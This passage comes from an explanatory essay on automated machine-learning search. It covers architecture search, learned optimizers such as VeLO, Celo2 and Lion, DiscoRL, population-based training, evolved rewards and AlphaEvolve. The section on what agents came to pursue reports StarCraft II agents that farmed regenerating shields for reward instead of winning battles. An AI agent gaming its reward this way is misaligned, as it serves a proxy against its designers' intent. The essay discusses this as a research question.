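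Most of the oddness in these designs had little effect on accuracy. On average, Wan and colleagues could switch off six of the least important operations in a design before accuracy fell detectably. Only three of the seven types of operation mattered: two sizes of convolution and the skip connection. One of the two cells hardly mattered. Counting only those three types and the important cell reduces the number of possible designs from about $10^{18}$ to about 1.2 million.

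The parts that did matter formed simple patterns that engineers already knew from classical networks. When Wan and colleagues required random designs to include these patterns, the designs matched or beat the best ones found by search.

Earlier search winners also resembled human designs. The recurrent cell that Zoph and Le found begins much like the LSTM, which people invented in 1997, and the search's options included memory variables copied from the LSTM. In AmoebaNet's final pools, unusually many connections led into each cell's output. Real and colleagues confirmed that this helps, but the designers of ResNeXt, a hand-made network, had already found the same thing.

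In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) used a random-number generator to produce some of the strangest layouts of the period, with tangled connections unlike what an engineer would normally draw. They noted that the NASNet search space gives every internal node exactly two inputs, and they removed that rule. In their best method, a program places the nodes in a ring, connects each one to its nearest neighbours, and then redirects many of the connections to random nodes. Every node performs the same ordinary convolution.

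These networks averaged 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 77.1% for ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network that needs about as much computation. The average covers five random networks, without selecting the best. In smaller test runs, every random network trained successfully. Networks from the same generator had similar accuracy, but accuracy could differ by 3 points between generators. Xie and colleagues conclude that human design had moved from the network to the generator. People still chose the operation, the rule for making connections, and the stages at which the image shrinks.

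This is some evidence that many wirings work, and so that engineers' habits are part of why networks look alike. It bears less on Pope's claim that few learning processes work well, because all these networks learned by ordinary gradient descent. The searches that arrived at familiar designs are also weak support for that claim, because they could only combine familiar parts.

### Searches with language models

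By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using the same kind of search to design language models that combine attention and state-space layers, like those in the 16-layer example. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, so a good hybrid uses it only where it helps most. The search can find new orders and proportions for the layers, but people invented both kinds of layer.

Language models now also do parts of the search itself. In *CoLLM-NAS* (Li, Lin and Wang, 2025), one language model plans where to look in a human-made set of possible designs, and another writes out the candidates. This improved accuracy by up to 0.6 points and made the search 3 to 10 times more efficient. In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues asked a language model to rank ten designs from a public benchmark without showing it their scores. It put about 95% of the pairs in the right order. The model may have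 learned what makes a network good, or its training data may have included the benchmark's published results.

In AgentNAS (Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the set of design options and a conventional algorithm searches it. This is still more restricted than letting an agent write whole architectures freely. AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks when compared with earlier searches and with networks that experts had designed for some of the tasks.

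Most of the gain came before the conventional search began. The language model's starting network already beat the best published result on ten tasks. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six of the tasks, and the search improved results by a statistically significant amount on three. On one of those three, which uses photos projected onto a sphere, the average error fell from 47.4% to 45.2%. Random search was again about as good as evolution, and each did better on three tasks.

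But the architecture mattered much more here than in the tests by Yang and colleagues. On the sphere task, the language model's first network had an error of 77.3%. Tuning only how it was trained lowered the error to 68.4%, whereas changing the architecture as well lowered it to 45.1%. Architecture made a bigger difference than training on five of the six tasks. The earlier finding that designs hardly matter seems to hold only when the search covers a narrow range of designs for a well-studied task.

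The designs remained recognisable. To predict who wins a chess game from the position on the board, three language models proposed very different starting networks: one with a separate branch for each type of piece, a transformer, and a convolutional network. The transformer and the convolutional network had no gates, which control how much of a signal passes through, and the search added them to both. The network with branches already had one gate per branch, and the search replaced these with a single gate where the branches meet. All three ended up with gates, a standard part, but remained different networks. For example, the search never added the transformer's attention to the convolutional network.

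On a fluid-flow task, all three language models started from the same published design, the Fourier neural operator. The search improved only the version whose options included a different way to build the design's central layer. In one of the other versions, every option for that layer kept its main operation, so the search had no meaningful choice to make.

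## What happens when the learning rule itself is searched for?

The networks that architecture search produced all learned by rules that people had written, usually some version of gradient descent. Researchers have also searched for the rule itself, either by training a small network to compute the updates or by evolving a short program. Some of the resulting rules match the best human-designed ones, and one beats them on a standard set of video games. People who have examined these rules have mostly found familiar ideas, sometimes implemented in new ways.

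### Training a network to do the updating

As a formula, one step of ordinary gradient descent is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, $f$ is the loss, $\nabla f(\theta_t)$ is the list of slopes (the gradient), and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the last term with the output of a second network, the learned optimizer:

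$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

The optimizer $g$ has its own weights, $\phi$. If it only multiplied each slope by $-\alpha$, it would be doing gradient descent. But it can compute something more complicated, and it has a memory, so its output can also depend on earlier slopes.

Training the optimizer means finding a good $\phi$, and the usual method is unrolling. The optimizer trains a network for $T$ steps, and the computer adds up the losses along the way:

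$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_f$ means an average over many training problems. The computer then works backwards through all the steps to estimate how a small change in $\phi$ would affect this total, and adjusts $\phi$ to lower it.

In a toy example, the network has a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, so the slope is $2w$. The optimizer has one adjustable number, $\phi$, and changes the weight by $-\phi$ times the slope. Starting from $w = 1$ with $\phi = 0.1$, two steps bring the weight to 0.8 and then 0.64, and the two losses add up to about 1.05. With $\phi = 0.2$, the weight goes to 0.6 and then 0.36, and the total is about 0.49, so the outer loop would raise $\phi$.

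Andrychowicz and colleagues used a recurrent network with two layers of 20 units as the learning rule. The same network updated every weight, with a separate memory for each. When training a small network to read handwritten digits, it learned faster than Adam, a standard optimizer, and it was still faster when the researchers doubled the number of hidden units or added a layer. But it failed when they changed the curve that each unit applies from a smooth S-shape to a sharp cut-off at zero. Adam works with either curve. The learned rule worked well only on networks that learn much like those it was trained on.

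### VeLO and its successors

Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) tried to fix this with scale. In *VeLO*, they trained one optimizer on a huge variety of small problems, including image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimizers. A tiny network computes the change to each weight of the model being trained. A larger network sets the tiny network's own weights, separately for each block of that model. The larger network's inputs include the current loss and the fraction of the run already completed.

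Working backwards through a long training run is unstable, because a slight change early on can alter everything that follows. Metz and colleagues instead made small random changes to the optimizer's weights, trained models to completion with each version, and moved the weights in the directions that lowered the final loss. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for a month.

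On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO without any tuning beat learning-rate-tuned Adam on every task. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss.

VeLO also did things that none of the hand-designed optimizers did. Its steps could be up to a million times larger in one part of a model than in another. VeLO was trained to minimize only the final loss, so a model's loss could stall or even rise in the middle of a run and then fall steeply just before the end. In a more familiar pattern, step sizes often grew at the start and shrank later, much like the warm-up and decay that engineers write into their schedules, although nobody had programmed this into VeLO.

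The learned optimizer's performance dropped as problems became less like those in its training. It fell behind standard optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. It had trouble continuing a run that had already finished, because every run in its own training had started from random weights. It also did poorly at reinforcement learning, and in one test a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

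An independent evaluation was less favourable even at moderate sizes. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, left on their default settings, on four larger tasks. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task and wasn't faster overall. It also needed some tuning after all, because the user has to enter the planned number of steps, and this number could decide whether a run reached its target in time. On one task, entering the full number worked and entering three quarters of it failed, while on another the reverse happened.

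Later groups have used far less computing. *Celo* (2025) describes an optimizer that took 24 GPU-hours to train. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report that its successor took 4.5 GPU-hours and learned from only four sets of 8×8-pixel images. Celo2 still trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights without becoming unstable, and did better than a well-tuned AdamW. That model was about a million times larger than the networks Celo2 had learned on.

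Part of the reason is that Celo2 leaves more to people. The user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, so the network learns only which way to move the weights. Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. This step evens out an update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. For biases and other weights that don't form a grid, Celo2 uses AdamW. On a model with 124 million weights, the best version of Celo2 practically tied with Muon, with a final loss of 3.3559 against 3.3564. The two differ only in the input to the borrowed step, which is the output of a small learned network in Celo2 and a running average of past slopes in Muon.

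Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, go further in the same direction. They first train their optimizer to imitate a human-designed one, then gradually shift the goal to lowering the loss alone. They also start many practice runs from a late stage of an earlier run, where learned optimizers tend to go wrong. Their version of Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones do.

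VeLO, the most freely learned of these optimizers, was the one that became unstable on large language models. The later ones scale better partly because their builders put human-designed parts back in. So far, making learned optimizers work reliably at scale has made them more like ordinary ones. That could change with more compute, since Celo2 and its successor learned from only four toy tasks.

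### What is inside a learned optimizer

A learned optimizer is itself a trained network, so we can ask whether it works in ways that people would recognise. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained one on each of four problems, the hardest of which was reading handwritten digits. Each beat carefully tuned standard optimizers on its own problem. The researchers then drew a graph for each optimizer, with the slope it receives on the horizontal axis and the resulting change in the weight on the vertical axis. The standard techniques are easy to spot on such a graph:

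| Technique | What it does | How it appears on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Takes a step in proportion to the slope | A straight line, steeper for a higher learning rate |
| Momentum | Keeps a weight moving the way it has been going | The line shifts up or down |
| Gradient clipping | Limits the effect of very large slopes | The ends of the line flatten out |
| Adaptive learning rate | Takes smaller steps after large slopes | The line becomes less steep |

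All of these appeared in the learned optimizers. The momentum was nearly the textbook kind, and in some cases its averaging rate exactly matched the best setting found by tuning. Two of the four optimizers also had a built-in learning rate schedule. Even with no input, their memory drifted along a fixed path, and the learning rate changed as it did.

The learned optimizers' adaptive learning rate has a similar effect to that of RMSProp, a standard method, but works through a new mechanism. RMSProp divides each step by the square root of a running average of the squared slopes. In the learned optimizers, a series of large slopes pulls the memory towards one of the two ends of an S-shaped curve, and the steps get smaller as the memory nears that end.

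Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that only the optimizer for digits used lower learning rates for biases (the constants that a network adds to its sums) than for other weights, and higher rates for later layers than for earlier ones. They stress that this is only a correlation. The optimizer might be responding to something else that differs between layers, such as the typical size of the slopes.

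So these optimizers learned many of the standard techniques from examples alone. This fits Pope's view that few learning processes work well. We would also expect it from such a narrow set-up, because an optimizer whose only input is the slope can do only a limited number of useful things with it. VeLO is much larger and has many more inputs, and Metz and colleagues mostly describe its outward behavior, so it may well contain less familiar mechanisms.

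### Searching over programs

A rule can also be a short piece of code, which people can at least read. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google tried to evolve whole learning algorithms. Each candidate is a program with three parts, which set up its memory, make a prediction and learn from the right answer. All three parts start out empty. Evolution inserts, deletes and alters instructions, using a list of about 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying two matrices, none of which computes a gradient.

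Working programs are rare in this space, sometimes as rare as one in $10^{12}$. Evolution still found linear models that learn by gradient descent, and then two-layer neural networks that learn by passing the error back through their layers. On a task made from pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the best program reached about 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients and averaged its weights over time, all of which engineers already did. When the researchers supplied very little data, evolution found a method similar to dropout, a standard technique that adds randomness to stop a network from memorising its examples.

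This is better evidence than architecture search provides that there are few good learning methods, because people had not included gradient descent among the search's options. But the tasks were very small, and people still chose the three-part layout and the list of operations. A search on much larger problems, with more computing power, might find methods that work on those problems but are useless on toy tasks.

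The same approach produced a practical optimizer once the search had a better place to start. Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, began with the code for AdamW and let evolution modify it. The result was Lion. To compare the two, write $g_t$ for the current gradient. Apart from a correction in the first steps, AdamW computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

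$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\left(\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

and Lion computes

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\left(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t$$

In both rules, $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and the term with $\lambda$ pulls every weight gently towards zero. In AdamW, $v_t$ is a running average of the squared gradients, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Lion drops $v_t$ and keeps only the sign of the blended gradient, $+1$ or $-1$, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the pull towards zero.

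AdamW and Lion behave differently when gradients are noisy. If a weight's gradient alternates between 3 and −1, its average is 1 and its average square is 5. AdamW moves the weight by about $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, times the learning rate, because the noise shrinks the step. Lion moves it by the full learning rate. Lion therefore needs a lower learning rate, typically a third to a tenth of AdamW's. It also stores one extra number per weight, while AdamW stores two, which saves a lot of memory on a large model.

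Chen and colleagues found that Lion improved the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and did about as well as Adam, or better, on language models. The evolved program was messier than these formulas. It had extra steps, such as an arcsine, which the researchers removed because the program worked just as well without them. The simplified version is close to signSGD, a method published in 2018 that also uses only the sign. Lion differs mainly in using one averaging rate for the step and a slower one for the memory. Few engineers would have tried this, but an engineer can read it in a minute.

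### A machine-found rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns to collect more reward. Nobody supplies the right answers, so the learning rule has to determine more than in the cases above. People usually choose something useful for the agent to predict, such as the total reward it can expect from each action, and write a rule for improving that prediction. In DQN, a well-known human-designed method, the target is the reward just received plus the total reward the agent predicts it can collect from the next situation onward.

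In 2020, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues presented Learned Policy Gradient, an early attempt to find such rules automatically, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The search determined both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. It used simple tasks such as grid mazes, but the resulting rule also worked on Atari games. In 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* argued that searches with little human structure had not succeeded, so the researchers kept a human framework and trained a network to fill in just one function. They then studied that function, understood it well enough to write it as an ordinary formula, and got a new algorithm that performed very well on simulated robots.

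DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is a much larger version of the freer approach. As Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, explain, each agent outputs its action probabilities together with extra predictions that have no meaning set in advance. A second network, the meta-network, takes in what the agent did, the rewards that followed, and the agent's own outputs. It then produces targets: the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have had. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to them. In simplified form, the agent's loss is

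$$L(\theta) = D(\hat{\pi}, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat{y}, y_\theta)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $y_\theta$ are the agent's action probabilities and predictions, $\hat{\pi}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the meta-network's targets for them, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are.

The meta-network starts out random, so its first targets are useless. A large population of agents learns from it, each in its own environment. From their results the computer calculates a meta-gradient, an estimate of how each of the meta-network's weights should change so that the agents earn more reward. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) gives figures for the scale of this process. Each agent lasted for between 20 million and 200 million steps before being replaced. The best version of Disco57, the rule learned from 57 Atari games, took about 34 billion steps in all. Disco103, learned from 103 environments, took 60 hours on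 2,048 TPU cores, or about 14 years on a single core.

After discovery, the researchers froze the rule and used it to train new agents from scratch. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 scored 13.86 on the Atari games, higher than any earlier human-designed rule. The score is an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Since the rule was discovered on these same games, games that had no part in its discovery are a better test. Disco57 also did very well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Oh and colleagues found that the rules carried over to environments with completely different observations and actions, and improved with more, and more varied, training environments.

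The extra predictions are probably the least familiar product of any of these searches. Oh and colleagues found that they forecast large rewards and how undecided the agent will soon be between its actions. Human-designed rules usually have the agent predict reward, but rarely its own future indecision. The rule uses the predictions in a more conventional way, building targets for current predictions out of later ones, as DQN does with its values.

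### Limits of DiscoRL

Disco103 also has a memory that builds up over an agent's lifetime. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) investigated what this memory does by multiplying all the rewards in a simple ball-catching game by a constant. With the memory working, agents learned to play well for any constant from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, they learned to play well only for constants from 1 to 1,000. So one thing the memory does is help agents learn from very small rewards. People have also written methods that adjust to the size of rewards, so this is another familiar function, even though the rule that performs it is unfamiliar.

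Luo also shows that an unequal comparison can easily make a rule look better than it is. After the game's controls were suddenly reversed, DQN did slightly better than Disco103 when both had equal-sized stores of old experience to relearn from. When the stores differed in size, Disco103 had seemed to recover much better than DQN.

Gaspard compared DQN and Disco103 on six ordinary games, and DQN did better on four. These tests used small agents with simple inputs and only 4 million steps, very different from the conditions in which Disco103 was found, so they are weak evidence of how it performs at full size. But they suggest that it isn't better than older rules everywhere.

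In the main experiment, Gaspard discovered a new rule using stranger environments, sixteen games whose workings and rewards came from random neural networks. The new rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including the six ordinary ones. Agents trained with it learned, for example, to land a simulated spacecraft, though not as well as agents trained with DQN. The search was a single run on a small budget, so a larger one might do better. The result is a modest success for Clune's idea of generated environments, because it shows that training a rule on games no person would invent can improve it on ordinary ones.

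In a commentary in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) argues that DiscoRL's main advance was a better search space, which people designed. The space is wide enough to contain new rules and smooth enough to search, but it effectively excludes "truly divergent conceptions of reinforcement learning". Lehman also doubts that a long series of small improvements will lead to endless innovation, and thinks that language models that write code could explore more like human researchers.

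### Do people still invent all the learning algorithms?

In 2021 Byrnes argued that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. Lion is now an exception, since it is widely known and Google has used it in its advertising systems. But it supports Byrnes's larger point, because the search modified an algorithm designed by people, and the result is easy to explain.

DiscoRL is a more serious counterexample. A search determined thousands of details of how its agents learn, including what they predict, and its developers had to run experiments to find out what the predictions meant. This is quite close to Byrnes's description of a search as lead designer, but people still decided that agents would follow targets, make predictions and maximise reward.

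Two of Byrnes's reasons for expecting human design to continue also look weaker. One was that slow trials give a search too little information. A meta-gradient provides far more information than a single pass or fail, because it estimates a useful change for every weight in the rule. The other was that an algorithm hidden inside a network would run very slowly. Moudgil and colleagues found that a fully learned version of Celo2 took no longer than Adam, because the update is a small part of each training step. This shows only that a small learned rule need not slow training, but a complete learning algorithm that has to plan and build up knowledge might still be slow.

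Slow trials are still a problem for optimizers, though. Nobody can afford to train thousands of large language models to improve one optimizer, so optimizers learn on small proxy tasks, and VeLO stopped working well on large models. Huang and colleagues note that hand-designed optimizers are still the usual choice. Slow trials are less of a problem for DiscoRL, because a computer can play billions of steps of Atari at a reasonable cost.

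## What happens when the search adjusts schedules and rewards during training?

Population-based training changes the training recipe while the networks are still learning, whereas most of the searches described so far choose a design first and then use it unchanged to train the final network. DeepMind researchers first used population-based training to adjust settings such as the learning rate, and later to adjust the rewards that game-playing agents learn from.

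### Copying the strong and changing the copies

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained between 10 and 80 networks side by side. In one version of the method, each network repeats these steps:

1. Train for a while with the current settings.
2. Compare the network's score with the scores of the rest of the population.
3. If the network is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%.
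4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, at random, and carry on training.

The process takes about as long as one ordinary run because the networks train at the same time. The table shows five networks, with invented scores, over two rounds of copying.

| Network | Learning rate, stage 1 | Score | Learning rate, stage 2 | Score | Learning rate, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 62 | 0.0010 | 70 | 0.0010 |
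| B | 0.0005 | 71 | 0.0005 | 78 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.0020 | 48 | 0.0006 | 80 | 0.0006 |
| D | 0.0001 | 55 | 0.0001 | 60 | 0.00048 |
| E | 0.0008 | 66 | 0.0008 | 73 | 0.0008 |

After stage 1, C is the worst and B the best, so the search copies B's weights and learning rate of 0.0005 to C, then multiplies C's new learning rate by 1.2 to get 0.0006. After stage 2, D is the worst and C the best, so D receives C's weights and a learning rate of 0.0006 × 0.8 = 0.00048.

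The weights now in D have trained at a learning rate of 0.0005, then at 0.0006, and will continue at 0.00048. That sequence is a schedule that nobody planned. With ten possible learning rates and twenty stages, there are $10^{20}$ schedules, and only ten of them keep the rate constant.

### Schedules that people hadn't tried

On a translation task, the learning rate followed nearly the same path as a schedule that engineers had tuned heavily. It started small, jumped a thousandfold and then decayed. The dropout settings rose almost tenfold, fell back to the starting value and then slowly climbed again. Jaderberg and colleagues say human experts don't consider schedules like this. Some of the movement may be chance, since the search changes the settings it copies whether or not the change helps. The overall gain was small, with the translation score rising from 22.30 to 22.65.

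The gains were larger in reinforcement learning. On a set of 3D tasks, the average score rose from 93% to 106% of human performance. Fixing the settings at the population's final values from the start worked less well than letting them change during training. On one maze level, copying helped only when it included both weights and settings. A population of 20 scored 82% of human performance with no copying, 82% when it copied only settings, 74% when it copied only weights, and 96% when it copied both.

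But copying weights also narrows the population. In the example, C's original weights disappear after stage 1 and D's after stage 2, so only three of the five starting networks still have descendants, and that number can never rise. When Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for a population of Atari agents and one of image generators, every final network in each tree came from a single starting network, though several families had survived for a long time first. Populations of ten or fewer tended to get stuck on poor solutions. A network with an unusual approach that takes a long time to produce good results would probably disappear early, much as it would in a search that judged networks on a short proxy task.

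### Populations of language models

Researchers have rarely used the method on language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) tried it on eight copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, which learned to solve puzzles whose answers a program can check. To preserve variety, they copied weights into a network only when it was far behind the best one. If the gap was smaller, they changed only the network's settings. The table shows average accuracy on new puzzles near the end of training.

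| Method | Good starting settings | Poor starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate runs | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 76.4% |

With good settings, copying alone was enough, and the best network was barely better than the best one from the separate runs (78.1% against 78.0%). So the method helped here mainly by rescuing runs that would otherwise have gone wrong. The schedules were again irregular but sensible overall, with large steps that needed little compute early on and more careful steps later. On a different set of tasks, Xu and colleagues took the population's typical final settings and used them throughout training for new networks. These networks beat the original separate runs but did not beat the population.

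All eight networks started from the same trained model, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights. The rewards also stayed the same throughout, so this was far from a search for new kinds of mind.

### Agents with evolved rewards

In Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena, a team scores by carrying the other team's flag back to its own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. Each player makes 4,500 moves in a five-minute game, but the game has only one result, and agents trained on that result alone learned nothing.

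Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, therefore gave each of 30 agents its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The training had two levels:

$$\text{inner: } \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{outer: } \max_{w}\; P(\text{team wins} \mid \pi_w)$$

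Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing moves, $\rho_t$ is the event at moment $t$, and $w(\rho_t)$ is the agent's reward for it. The discount $\gamma$, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for less, and $\pi_w$ is the agent trained on the rewards $w$. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning trained each agent to earn more of its own rewards. In the outer loop, agents that tended to lose received the weights, settings and reward table of a better agent. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%.

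People decided which of the 13 events were good and which were bad, and the search started from random sizes between 0.1 and 10 for the rewards and penalties. The search could change only how much each event counted, because a 20% change can never turn a reward into a penalty and the table had no entries for anything else.

Within those limits, the rewards changed in a way a human coach might recognise. Jaderberg and colleagues charted three of them. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the other team both doubled. Agents also defended their base more towards the end.

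After about 450,000 games, the agents beat strong human players on maps that neither had seen. On average, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional games testers practised against the agents for twelve hours but won only 25% of games on new maps. Fast reactions were only part of the explanation. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports that strong humans won 21% of the time against agents trained with a reaction delay of about a quarter of a second.

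The evolved rewards probably contributed to the agents' success. In a variant without opponents, agents trained with Quake's standard points collected 14 flags per match, and otherwise similar agents with evolved rewards collected 23. Adding a second, slower memory to the network raised this to 37.

### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a population differently, as a source of opponents. In this game, an agent that trains against copies of itself can cycle through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. AlphaStar's league therefore kept frozen copies of earlier agents, so agents kept facing old strategies after stronger ones appeared.

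According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an early version also gave each agent its own objective, such as beating one particular opponent or winning while building more of a certain unit, and changed these objectives during training. One professional player who lost to it 5–0 said it had shown "strategies I hadn't thought of before", while another described "a very human style of gameplay".

In the version that reached the top league of human players, people fixed the agents' roles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes training three main agents, three "main exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the whole league. An exploiter could stay useful without being a good all-round player, so the league kept some of the variety that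 copying would have removed. The exploiters tried mixtures of units quite different from those the main agents used.

Human play still constrained what the agents learned. All of them started by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and later training penalized them for choosing moves that the imitation-trained agent wouldn't. Some of the training also rewarded them for following the opening of a particular human game. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues removed all the human data, and the main agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 149. Without human examples, the agents hardly learned to play, even though the league gave them a strong incentive to find new strategies.

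### Evolved losses and rewards written by language models

A search can also rewrite the objective as a formula. In *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization* (2019), Gonzalez and Miikkulainen evolved losses for a network that reads handwritten digits. The most notable one, Baikal, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\log y_i - \frac{x_i}{y_i}\right)$$

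where $n$ is the number of classes, $y_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network becomes surer of the right answer. With two classes, Baikal is 1.69 when the right one has a probability of 50%, reaches its minimum of 1.49 at about 71%, and rises to 2.81 at 99%. It penalises a nearly perfect answer more heavily than a coin toss.

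Baikal still improved accuracy, which reached 98.4% after 2,000 training steps, against 97.0% with cross-entropy. *Evolving GAN Formulations for Higher Quality Image Synthesis* (2021) explains that the loss prevents overconfidence. That is a familiar aim, though few engineers would pursue it this way. The outer score counted only right and wrong answers, so the search could produce a network that was much less confident in its answers.

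In reinforcement learning, *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) replaced the agent's loss formula with a small network, and evolved that network to make agents earn more reward. These agents learned faster than agents trained with a standard method on several simulated tasks. However, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that each evolved loss worked only for a small family of tasks.

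More recent systems use a language model to write the reward as program code. Eureka established the basic loop, in which the model writes a reward, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *EvoNav* (2026) applies a similar loop to robots that move among people. The language model starts from a simple reward based on an existing system and writes several variants in Python. It then alters the promising ones or combines their strengths. In an invented example, it might start with code that gives 10 points for reaching the destination and takes off 1 point for coming within half a metre of a person, then add a penalty for sudden turns.

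A reward written as code can use anything that the program can calculate, so this space is far larger than a table of 13 numbers. But the model starts from a human design, and people choose the measures that determine which rewards the search keeps. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods like Eureka tend to produce very complicated rewards and may need extensive search because they treat a task as a whole, so it divides the task into short stages. *R²E* (2026) keeps Eureka's loop but gives several language models specialised roles so that they explore different ideas. Researchers have also applied the same approach to learning rules, and *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) applies it to rules for training language models.

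### What the agents came to pursue

A new reward changes which behaviour gets reinforced, while a new architecture affects an agent's goals only through what the agent learns. Small details of the reward can matter a lot. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes StarCraft II agents that were rewarded for damaging enemy units or their shields. Because shields grow back, the agents learned to exploit them to collect more reward, even though this was a poor way to win battles.

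People wrote that reward, and a search like the one for Capture the Flag would tend to remove it, because agents that farm shields would lose to agents that fight properly. Searching over rewards could keep agents closer to what their designers want in cases like this. But the outer loop can correct a reward only if it makes agents lose more games, since agents with different goals rank equally if they win equally often.

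Jaderberg and colleagues write that evolved rewards let agents "generate their own internal goals", but they measured how often agents won, what agents did during games and what information their networks contained. To find out whether an agent valued tagging for its own sake, they would have needed games in which tagging makes the team lose. Base defence rose alongside the penalty for enemy captures. The penalty may have caused this rise, but the agents were also becoming more skilled, which could explain it instead.

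The measurements inside the network have a similar limit. Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether they could read the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions from the network's activity. They often could, and a single unit tracked the answer to one of them, whether the agent's teammate had the flag. So the agents represented many things that human players care about, but questions written by people would miss any concept that people don't have.

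They also sorted two-second clips of play into 32 types of behaviour and compared how often agents and humans did each. The agents played most like humans after 200,000 games, shortly after they had overtaken strong human players, and less so at the end of training. The agents may have begun to pursue something different, or they may simply have become better at winning.

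## How do AlphaEvolve and automated AI scientists look for better AI?

Most of the searches described so far chose among parts that people had listed, or made small random changes to a design. A search that uses a language model depends less on such a list, because the model can rewrite almost any part of a program. The search is still limited by what the model tends to propose, which code people let it edit and how they score the results.

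### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. A database holds earlier programs and their scores. The system picks one program to improve and a few others as inspiration.
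2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background that the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes an edit by giving the exact lines to replace and the new lines. A fast version of Gemini supplies many proposals, and a stronger version supplies occasional better ones.
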